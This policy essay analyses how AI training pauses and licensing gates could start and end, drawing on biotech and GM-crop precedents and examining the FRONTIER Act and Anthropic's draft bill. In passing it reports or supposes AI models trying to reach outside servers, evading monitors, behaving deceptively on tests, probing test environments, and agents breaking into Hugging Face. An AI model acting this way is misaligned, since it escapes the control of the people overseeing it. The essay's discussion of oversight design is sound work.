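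During reinforcement learning, monitors flag a possible attempt by the model to reach an outside server. Nobody can explain the alert within 30 minutes, so the run pauses automatically. The next morning an engineer traces the alert to a badly configured tool, and training resumes. The false alarm delays training by a day, a small loss compared with letting a real escape continue overnight.

Before internal use, the developer submits a safety case for ordinary programming and another for research on its next model. Its safety board accepts the first. The authority rejects the research case because the monitors often lose track of what the model is doing during long tasks. The developer can reapply after 60 days with better monitoring. In the meantime, employees can use the model for work they can check.

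The developer then applies to offer the model through its website and to publish the weights. Outside testers fail to get dangerous help from the website version, so the authority approves it on condition that the developer reports serious misuse. The authority doesn't allow the developer to publish the weights, because anyone who had them could remove the safeguards.

A real regime would face harder cases than this example, and the gates themselves would cause several of its problems. If each of the four gates independently delays 5% of safe models by mistake, about 19% of safe models will be delayed at least once. If every gate relies on the same tests, a model that can behave deceptively on those tests may pass every gate. The gates should therefore use different kinds of evidence, as they do in this example, which uses forecasts, security trials, incident records and attacks on the safeguards.

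The rules need to cover late decisions by the authority. If a late decision counts as a refusal, an understaffed authority can halt an industry without deciding anything. If it counts as approval, developers have a reason to submit thousands of pages just before the deadline. One solution is to let training continue to the next checkpoint when the developer has filed complete evidence and the authority is late, but to treat a late decision as a refusal for irreversible steps, such as publishing the weights.

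### How a measure ends

Each of these measures also needs an exit condition, and the simplest is a date. Developers can plan around it, and a government that wants to extend the measure has to act openly. The FRONTIER Act, for example, uses expiry periods. But the date may arrive before anybody has done the necessary work, as when a 90-day pause ends while a crucial 120-day test is still running.

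In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, which came close to setting a restart date. *‘Beyond our control’*, in The Business Times, reports that the company could delay further if it was dissatisfied with its progress on safety and security. The pause therefore combines a minimum length with a technical condition, and Anthropic itself judges whether it has met that condition.

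A pause serves its purpose better if ending it depends on technical evidence. Help Net Security reported that in August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller runs produced evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. This resembles the first gate, with the developer as both applicant and judge. The smaller runs were useful because they could produce evidence without exposing anyone to the full model, but they could not reveal what would emerge only at the larger scale.

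An industry-wide measure would require everyone to agree on what developers must show. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to locate capability thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). If the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of one in eight, its perplexity is eight, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. OpenAI calls this its closest approximation to a model's IQ. To pass the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model.

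Perplexity is easy to calculate, but comparing it between companies would require using the same text and adjusting for how each model divides text into tokens. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at carrying out tasks without improving its perplexity, so the measure could miss the kind of progress that worries people most. Perplexity is a promising start for deciding when a model needs a new demonstration of safety, but it would be a poor basis for lifting a pause on one.

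A pause becomes a ban that nobody voted for if lifting it depends on a technical condition that no developer can meet, such as the proof of safety that "super-strong" precaution demands. The regulator can reduce this risk by publishing which tests would satisfy the condition, funding research on them and reviewing the condition at fixed intervals. If researchers conclude that no test could satisfy it, the government should have to defend a ban openly or choose a different condition.

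A fresh political decision addresses whether people want the technology at the risk that remains, which tests cannot determine. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Both conditions are needed because the public could support an unsafe system, and is entitled to refuse the remaining risk even if scientists reach a consensus.

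The statement does not define either condition. A government that adopted it would have to choose a scientific body and decide how much dissent a consensus allows. If 90% of specialists thought a system safe and the other 10% expected it to kill everyone, it is far from obvious that the 90% should prevail. A legislative vote would be a more accountable test of public support than an opinion poll, but one country's legislature cannot consent for people elsewhere who bear the same risk.

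The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a more detailed proposal in November 2025 as a draft international agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, restrict research that could lead to superintelligence, and track advanced chips to check that members complied. The hypothetical run of 3 × 10^26 operations would be 300 times the limit. The restrictions would last until development could proceed without the dangers they are meant to prevent. MIRI's researchers acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement did not exist.

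Of these exits, the technical showing seems best for an individual run, because the developer can work to meet it. A ban on a whole class of models affects everybody and should end by a political decision that considers the technical evidence. Dates are most useful as review deadlines, when the authority would have to publish the evidence and either renew the measure or let it lapse. Renewal should be easier for a measure that protects against irreversible harm, but automatic renewal would make the deadline pointless. Biologists who paused risky experiments had to work out similar terms for resuming them.

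### Work abroad and idle hardware

The most common objection to a national pause is that the work will continue in other countries. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first. He would slow development instead. Critics think this gives too little protection. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat quoted in Common Dreams, wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

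Whether developers would move their work to escape a rule depends partly on what the rule covers. A company could transfer a small research team within weeks, but the largest training runs need huge data centres and scarce chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* expects governance to focus on five to ten companies, and notes that many of the steps in making advanced chips are each carried out by only one to three firms worldwide. Governments could use that concentration to deny chips to developers that leave to escape the rules. They would have less leverage over a rival country that already has chips or learns to make its own.

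A pause that takes effect only if rivals also stop would avoid handing them the lead, but it requires everyone to believe that the others will keep their word. Mengesha cites experiments in which players contributed money to avert a climate disaster. Cooperation collapsed when the players did not know where the dangerous threshold lay, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. Governments and companies do not know where the dangerous threshold for AI lies either, which favours agreeing on a visible condition, such as a limit on computation, even if it is a poor measure of the danger.

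Even a pause that covers everyone could make the restart more dangerous. Suppose that chip factories keep running, and that each year the number of available chips doubles and researchers double what they can achieve with each operation. After a two-year pause, a developer could train a model with 16 times the effective computation in the same number of days. The first model after the pause might then be far more capable than any that testers had seen.

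Governments could limit chip production or require chips to stay switched off, but this would make the pause much more expensive and also hold back harmless uses. Restarting in steps would cost less. Anderljung and colleagues mention avoiding large jumps in capability between generations as a possible safety standard. A regulator could allow each new model at most four times the effective computation of the last one that passed its tests. Developers would need two generations to use the sixteenfold increase, and testers could examine the first before anyone began the second.

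## What happened when other fields paused first and wrote rules later?

Scientists and governments have several times stopped risky work before anyone had written rules for resuming it. The closest precedents for an AI pause are recombinant DNA research in the 1970s, US experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and genetically modified crops in the European Union. In each case, people acted on little evidence. The recombinant DNA pause ended within seven months, the EU's pause on modified crops lasted more than five years, and a US suspension of virus experiments that began in 2025 was still in force in mid-November 2026.

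### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined together from different organisms. By 1973 they could insert a foreign gene into a bacterium, which copied the gene as it multiplied. The bacterium was usually *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to modify *E. coli* with DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped.

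In April 1974 Berg gathered a small group of scientists at MIT. In July they published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can multiply in bacteria. For experiments that joined other animal DNA to bacterial DNA, they asked only for caution. Nobody had fallen ill, and the group acknowledged that it was judging a potential risk with hardly any data.

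In the letter, Berg's group also proposed who should do the work needed to end the pause. They asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to appoint a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed" and the first voluntary one in the history of science.

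About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, along with lawyers and journalists. The scientists concluded that most recombinant DNA work could resume behind suitable barriers after a general pause of seven months. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended matching the barriers to the estimated risk, starting with strict ones and relaxing them as knowledge improved. It also recommended keeping a few experiments off limits.

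NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the letter. They combined physical and biological containment. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory following good practice, to P4, a sealed laboratory used for the deadliest germs. Biological containment ran from EK1, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, to EK3, a crippled strain that had also passed tests in animals. For an EK2 strain, no more than one cell in 100 million could preserve the inserted DNA under conditions like those outside the laboratory. A litre of dense culture holds about a trillion bacteria, so spilling one might still leave 10,000 survivors, a good reason to use both kinds of containment. Researchers could trade one kind against the other, so for most primate DNA they could use either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2.

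The evidence that justified relaxing the rules came largely after the pause. NIH scientists working in a P4 laboratory put DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus, into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. They reported in 1979 that the DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself. Berg's group had asked everyone to defer this experiment, among others, so an indefinite moratorium would have prevented the test that showed the fear was exaggerated. NIH loosened its guidelines from 1979 and soon exempted most experiments, but it kept the framework and did not propose replacing it until August 2026. The the policy proposed in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover all biohazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk research.

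Most of the people who assessed the risk at Asilomar wanted to do the experiments. They left deliberate misuse and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda, despite the meeting's reputation as a model of scientific responsibility. Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha, who study the politics of science, objected in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015) that the meeting reduced a public question to a technical one about laboratory safety. Residents near the laboratories had similar doubts, and in July 1976, weeks after NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium on the riskier work at Harvard and MIT. A review board of local residents studied the research for several months and recommended letting it proceed with extra safeguards.

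### Gain-of-function research

The gain-of-function research that worries governments alters a pathogen in ways that could make it more harmful or easier to spread. Researchers do it to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic, and to prepare vaccines. Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* describes how two groups made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers responded in 2012 with a voluntary moratorium, which they planned to hold for 60 days but kept for a year.

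The US government imposed its own pause in October 2014. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* attributes the decision to a series of safety incidents at government laboratories. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and forgotten vials of smallpox had turned up on the NIH campus. These incidents were relevant because they showed that good laboratories make mistakes, but neither involved a gain-of-function experiment, so they provided no information about how dangerous the enhanced viruses were.

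The pause covered new federal funding for projects that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. The U.S. Government (2014) asked scientists already funded for such work to pause it voluntarily. Agency heads could grant exceptions for work urgently needed for public health or national security. The pause stopped 21 projects at first, but NIH later let ten resume, so the initial scope was probably too wide.

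On paper, this pause had a better plan for ending than the one in 1974. A federal advisory board on biosecurity would assess the risks and benefits and draft recommendations, and the National Academies would hold a conference to discuss them. The government would then adopt a policy and end the pause. The government allowed six months for the deliberations and three for the policy, but the board took 19 months, and the government took another 19 to act on its advice.

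Some of the first delay had a scientific cause. NIH commissioned a risk-benefit study of more than 1,000 pages from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Laboratories had collected too little data on human error for Gryphon to estimate the probability of accidents reliably, so it mostly compared the enhanced strains with natural ones. The board concluded in May 2016 that only a small share of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. The second delay is harder to excuse, because the analysis was finished by then.

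The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for reviewing individual projects. Before funding work that might create an enhanced pandemic pathogen, officials had to consider whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method would work as well. Very few projects reached this review. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department had not made clear what "reasonably anticipated" meant in its test for which projects to refer for review. That phrase came from the 2014 announcement, so researchers still lacked a clear standard after a pause of more than three years and another five years of practice.

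A 2024 policy widened the oversight. It set out two categories of research, and NIH noted that the first would cover many more agents than before. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump ordered a suspension of federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and a replacement policy within 120 days. On 7 May, NIH's *Implementation Update* announced that the agency would no longer accept applications for such work. The government had named three groups of viruses in 2014, but according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025), NIH's working definition now covered research that could cause disease by making any infectious agent or toxin more harmful or transmissible.

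The wide definition covered research that few people think could cause a pandemic. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that agencies suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the others were antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen.

The replacement policy arrived in July 2026, more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or recreating an extinct one. Federal agencies may not fund research that has a substantial risk of producing any of these outcomes and could have "significant negative societal consequences". Borderline projects go to a single independent review body, which should normally decide within 90 days. A researcher who fails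 to report banned work can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The suspension continued after the policy was published. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the suspension will end once agencies have issued their guidance and the review body exists. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue the guidance in one place and 180 in another, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, still listed the flagged projects as paused and advised institutions to watch for guidance. Neither deadline had passed, but the affected researchers had been waiting for about a year and a half.

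Even supporters of strict oversight have doubts about the new rules. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, called the 2014 pause "really excellent news" in Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. In 2026, according to 虎嗅网, he told a reporter that the new policy could turn out either too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the strategy chief of the American Society for Microbiology argues for spending on safe facilities and training instead. Twelve years after the first funding pause, RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) still urges agencies to adopt defined criteria for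 the banned category.

### Genetically modified crops in the EU

The EU's pause on genetically modified (GM) crops began without any formal decision. The EU already had an approval procedure, but it approved no new GM products between October 1998 and May 2004. In June 1999 five governments (Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg) declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. Together they had enough votes to stop a proposal, and the European Commission largely no longer pushed for approvals. The Commission published its Communication on precaution during the pause.

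The evidence of harm was weak. EU scientific committees had assessed many of the products and mostly found no reason to expect danger. But after years of official reassurance, the public had recently learned that "mad cow" disease could infect people. In 1999, a laboratory study also suggested that pollen from GM maize could kill monarch butterfly caterpillars. Many people also objected that they could not tell which foods contained GM ingredients, a complaint that applied even if the crops were safe.

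The EU wrote new rules while the standstill continued. Directive 2001/18/EC requires an environmental risk assessment for each GM organism, limits marketing consent to ten years before renewal, and obliges the company to monitor the product after sale. Under its step-by-step principle, a developer reduces containment and increases the scale of release gradually, and only if evaluation of the earlier steps supports the next one. A new maize plant would typically go from the glasshouse to small field trials and then to commercial planting. Labelling and traceability rules followed in 2003, and the Commission approved a type of sweetcorn for import in May 2004.

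The five governments had got the rules they asked for, which covered how to assess and label GM crops, but these could not settle whether Europeans wanted the crops. Member states continued to deadlock in votes on new crops, which usually left the Commission to decide. In 2015 the EU let governments opt out of growing crops it had approved, and more than half did so for all or part of their territory.

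### The WTO ruling and provisional measures

The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the standstill at the World Trade Organization in 2003. The EU denied that a moratorium existed. In 2006 a WTO panel found that there had been one from June 1999 to August 2003, and that it had caused "undue delay" in the approval procedure, which trade law forbids. The panel also found undue delay in 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined.

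The panel objected that the EU had accepted applications for GM crops and then avoided deciding on them. It did not accept waiting for better legislation or more mature science as a general excuse. It did not decide whether GM crops were safe, or whether the EU could require approval before sale. The EU could have refused a product, or approved it with conditions, and then defended that decision. The Commission counted deliberately doing nothing as a possible response to risk, but in this case no institution would admit to having chosen it.

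For cases in which the science really is incomplete, the WTO has a special rule. The Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (the SPS Agreement) covers trade restrictions that protect people, animals and plants from diseases, pests and unsafe food. It normally requires a government to base a restriction on a risk assessment. Article 5.7 allows a provisional measure without one, and WTO judges have read four conditions into it:

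- The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
- The government bases the measure on the pertinent information that is available.
- It seeks the additional information needed for a more objective assessment of the risk.
- It reviews the measure within a reasonable period.

The last two conditions are continuing duties, so a measure that was lawful at first can become unlawful if the government does no further work. WTO judges found that about four years was too long for Japan to go without reviewing its import rules for fruit, partly because the missing information would have been fairly easy to collect.

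"Insufficient" also has a narrower meaning than "uncertain". In a later dispute over Japanese restrictions on apples, the judges held that evidence is insufficient when it does not permit an adequate risk assessment. If scientists can complete an adequate assessment, Article 5.7 does not apply, even if they remain uncertain about parts of it. The panel ruled against six EU countries' bans on particular GM products for this reason. The EU had already approved those products and its own committees had assessed them, so the panel concluded that the evidence was sufficient, whether or not the six governments agreed with the committees' conclusions.

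Article 5.7 is more useful as a template for drafting an AI rule than as a legal defense for a pause in AI training, because the SPS Agreement does not cover computer models. Under an equivalent rule for AI, METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, whose results ranged from 11 to over 270 hours, would plausibly count as insufficient evidence. A regulator could then hold the model back temporarily, but would have to commission better tests and review the results to keep the hold in place.

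### Why some pauses ended sooner

Each pause had some stated purpose, but they differed in who had to do the work and what happened if it was late.

| Pause | Who had to write the rules | Planned length | Actual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | NIH committee, after an international meeting | Until the meeting, early in 1975 | 7 months, with full guidelines after 23 |
| H5N1 flu, 2012 | No single body | 60 days | 12 months |
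| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Advisory board, then the government | Under a year | 38 months |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2025 | White House, then each agency | 120 days for the policy | Over 18 months by mid-November 2026 |
| EU crops, 1998 | EU institutions, without a date | None | 67 months |

The shortest pause had a definite task and a named author, while the longest had no deadline and no institution that admitted responsibility for it. This supports giving every pause a task and an author, but they are not enough to prevent overruns, since the 2014 and 2025 suspensions had both and still overran badly.

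The people writing the rules also had different incentives. Berg and his colleagues had stopped their own experiments and could not restart them until the rules existed. The EU governments that blocked approvals lost little by waiting, since most of the cost fell on seed companies and foreign farmers. US officials missed their own deadlines in both suspensions, while other people's research stood still. A pause is more likely to end on time if the people writing the rules lose something by being late, or at least have to defend an extension in public. But people who are eager to resume may write lenient rules, so outsiders need a say in them.

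The 1974 pause may also have succeeded because recombinant DNA turned out to be much safer than its inventors feared, so almost any sensible rules would have worked. Enhanced flu viruses may be as dangerous as they look, and even the best procedure would not end the disagreement about them. With so few cases, we cannot separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of the hazard.

### How far the comparison carries over to AI

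AI researchers have drawn on Asilomar for years. In 2009 the computer scientist Eric Horvitz convened a panel there on the long-term future of AI, and in 2017 a larger meeting at the same place produced 23 principles. Neither group paused any work or wrote rules resembling the P and EK levels. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called for a pause of at least six months on training models more powerful than GPT-4, and cited gain-of-function research as a technology society had paused before. The letter also proposed developing shared safety protocols, but no institution took this on and no leading developer paused training.

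Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) also lists the recombinant DNA moratorium as one of many examples of people holding back from a valuable technology. The moratorium is a fair answer to the claim that restraint never happens, but it does not show that restraint would work when a technology earns its developers a great deal of money.

Berg doubted that his method would transfer. In *Nature* in 2008, he wrote that most of the scientists at Asilomar worked in public institutions and could speak without worrying about an employer's interests. Genentech, the first major company built on recombinant DNA, was founded in 1976, after the moratorium had ended. Berg thought that scientists and the public should agree on regulation early, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated a field. He was writing about biology, but corporate scientists already dominate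 frontier AI, so by his reasoning it is already too late there.

The number of developers is less of an obstacle than people often assume, because far fewer companies train frontier models than there were laboratories able to do genetic engineering in 1975. But AI companies have no common funder. NIH could make its guidelines a condition of the grants that most US academic biologists depended on, and no agency has similar power over AI companies. Even in biology this power is limited. The U.S. Government acknowledges in its 2026 policy that stopping dangerous research at every US institution would require further legislation. An AI pause would need such a law from the start, or an agreement among competitors.

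Long delays in writing rules are a bigger problem in AI because the technology advances quickly. The viruses in laboratory freezers were no more dangerous in 2017 than in 2014. But if effective computation quadruples each year, as in the earlier example, developers could train with about 80 times as much after a 38-month pause. Rules written at the start would have been designed for much weaker models. An AI pause therefore needs either rules written faster than the US government wrote them after 2014 or controls on how developers restart.

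Containment is the weakest part of the analogy. The 1976 guidelines worked partly because biologists could measure how well a weakened strain survived, and bacteria do not try to escape. A frontier model may look for gaps in its test environment, as OpenAI's did in September 2026, and may behave differently when it recognises a test. AI researchers have no equivalent of an EK2 strain, which would be a model that can do useful work inside the laboratory but reliably fails outside it.

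The EU's step-by-step principle transfers better to AI because it works much like a series of licensing gates for a model. It also has a similar limit, since pollen can carry a gene beyond the test plot and a developer cannot take back stolen or published weights.

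## How do present laws and bills divide the decision?

The European Union and three US states have passed rules for frontier models, and members of the US Congress have proposed several more. These laws and bills share many features, including compute thresholds and incident reports, but they differ over what happens once somebody suspects that a model is dangerous. They can be compared by what the trigger is, who finds the facts, who decides, what the decision-maker may order, who bears the burden of proof, how long an order lasts and how it ends.

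The lawyer Tam noted in *United States* in late November 2026 that none of the US federal bills before Congress had become law. That Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its supporters have to introduce it again.

### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

The most detailed US proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports five original cosponsors, including the bill's co-author, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

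The bill licenses the inspectors and leaves developers unlicensed. A large developer must register before it develops or operates a frontier model, but the registration only records its owners, addresses and contacts, and the US House of Representatives text contains no grounds for refusing it. The duties then grow with the size of the company, measured over the previous 36 months:

- Any developer that trains a model above 10^26 operations must publish a report when it releases the model, and must tell the government about a critical safety incident within 72 hours.
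- A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for a yearly audit.
- A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must also hire a licensed independent verifier to assess whether its safeguards are adequate.

A developer has to meet both financial tests, so a company that had spent $20 billion on training but had no product to sell would count as neither large nor very large. It could build a model as dangerous as any other developer's without a safety framework, an audit or a verifier.

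A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, may raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but may not lower it. The Under Secretary must review it at least every two years and take account of advances in algorithms, but those advances are mostly reasons to lower it. If researchers every year double what they can achieve with each operation, then after three years a run of 1.25 × 10^25 operations will produce a model as capable as a run of 10^26 does today, and the bill will not cover it. A threshold that can only rise keeps regulation from gradually extending to small companies, but it also prevents the regulator from responding when dangerous capabilities appear in models trained with less computation, a problem that Caputo and others identified.

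### Catastrophic, imminent and acceptable

Three definitions determine when the government may act. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage to property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model helps with a weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A thousand separate cyberattacks that each did $2 million of damage would not meet the definition, even though the total would be $2 billion. A fall in share prices doesn't count either.

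The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires the risk to be present or impending, but not the catastrophe itself. A model that could help somebody make a weapon next year may therefore meet the definition today, because it may already present a foreseeable and material risk. A developer would argue that this reading makes "imminent" almost redundant, and that Congress must have meant a catastrophe that is close at hand. The courts would probably have to choose between the text of the definition, which supports the first reading, and the ordinary meaning of "imminent", which supports the second.

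The standard for safeguards is different. Verifiers assess whether a developer has achieved acceptable mitigation, which the US House of Representatives bill defines as "risk mitigation adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits" of the model "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk".

Suppose two models each carry a 1% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $100 billion. The first has anticipated benefits of $200 billion and the second has $60 billion. If benefits must outweigh the expected loss, only the first is acceptable, although both put the public in the same danger. The first developer could also leave out a $10 million safeguard that would halve its model's risk, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. The British standard of reasonable effort would require that safeguard, and a fixed ceiling on risk would treat the two models alike.

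It is a separate question whether a verifier is the right person to weigh a cure for a disease against a chance of mass death. The emergency power does not require this weighing, because the Secretary of Commerce only has to find an imminent catastrophic risk, regardless of the benefits.

### How an emergency order works

A verifier that finds a model's safeguards inadequate, in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, but the referral doesn't require this, and the Secretary can also act without one. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need their agreement, so the political appointee who heads the department can overrule its specialists.

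The first step is a provisional order, which the Secretary can issue on only a preliminary determination, before anyone has prepared a technical assessment. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too close to allow it. The order lasts at most 45 days, and the Secretary may not issue another to stop the same activity unless the facts have materially changed.

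To keep the model suspended for longer, the Secretary must issue a final order while the provisional one is still in force. The final order requires a written finding with supporting facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that date.

The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary bears the burden of proving that "adequate evidence supports the order", but the Secretary (or a hearing officer whom the Secretary chooses) also judges whether the government has met that burden. Except for constitutional challenges, no court can review a provisional order until there is a final one. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., can then set aside the final order if it is arbitrary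 or unlawful, a standard that usually favours the government.

The rules for ending an order are the best part of the bill. Every order must state the criteria for lifting it and describe what the developer could do to remove the danger, if anything would. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets the criteria, or once the activity would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer can apply to have an order lifted at any time and must get an answer within 14 days. The EU's standstill on GM crops had none of these features.

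The FRONTIER Act omits one element of a good provisional measure, the duty in world trade law to look for better evidence. The Act gives the Secretary 45 days to turn a preliminary determination into a finding, but it does not require anyone to run tests in that time. The Under Secretary may order an extra assessment, but only of a very large developer.

Two further provisions stop people from getting around the process. An order also covers models the developer makes by modifying the suspended one, and later models trained largely on its outputs. The bill also bars any federal official, including the President, from restricting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through the emergency power. That bar would not apply to an agency acting for another reason, so lawyers would argue over the real motive for a measure such as the June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models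 under export rules.

Defying an order costs up to $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully can go to prison for ten years.

### The gap before the emergency

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the idea of licensed verifiers, welcomed the bill the day it was introduced, but was also the first to criticize it for letting the government act too late. It wanted the government to have more tools for making companies close gaps in their safeguards early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

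In an ordinary assessment, a verifier that finds a weakness recommends a correction. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough, and the government receives the results within 30 days of the original report. Under the US House of Representatives text, a developer could be fined for hiding information or missing these deadlines, but it has no express duty to make the correction. The department might create that duty through its regulations, but as the bill is written, a developer could meet the deadline with a plan to do very little.

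An emergency order can be mild, restricting one use of a model or allowing training to continue only with specified safeguards. The Secretary therefore has a choice of measures, as proportionality requires, but even the mildest depends on the same severe trigger. The looser reading of "imminent" would make that trigger easier to meet, but it seems unwise to rest the whole scheme on a court accepting that reading.

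In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a committee to amend the bill's July text in September to add rules on containing models (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). He was responding to a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Obernolte told a conference in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that a full House vote was possible in December (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

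Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, and on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a stronger version. *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that this version would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, which is close to what Fathom had asked for. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that it would require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

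The bill's effect on state law has also changed. The July version would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. Emergency orders under the bill expire after weeks or months, but this restriction on states has no end date. A Utah legislator quoted in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) attacks a three-year limit, but that limit comes from an earlier draft. Under Trahan's outline, federal law would set a minimum and states could go further. As of 29 November, she had not released the full text (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

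### Anthropic's draft and the judge

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Its trigger is similar in size, but a court would make the decision. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the trigger as a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and report such a risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model.

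Nobody else in the federal government could suspend it. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the rules in the policy paper behind the draft would apply to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget is above $1 billion. They would therefore cover a company with huge spending and no revenue, which the FRONTIER Act's tiers do not.

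The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary stop a model first and justify the order afterwards, while Anthropic's draft requires the government to persuade a judge first and leaves the model in use until the judge rules. Courts can act within hours in an emergency, but a judge has no staff who can test a model, and would have to decide between the department's experts and the company's.

The draft met hostility from people who usually support regulation, and *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reports that the company was on the defensive. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. Officials can currently try any existing power that seems to fit, but the draft would leave them with a single slow one. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill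 Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, objects that the draft would override important state laws and offer some transparency but little enforcement in return.

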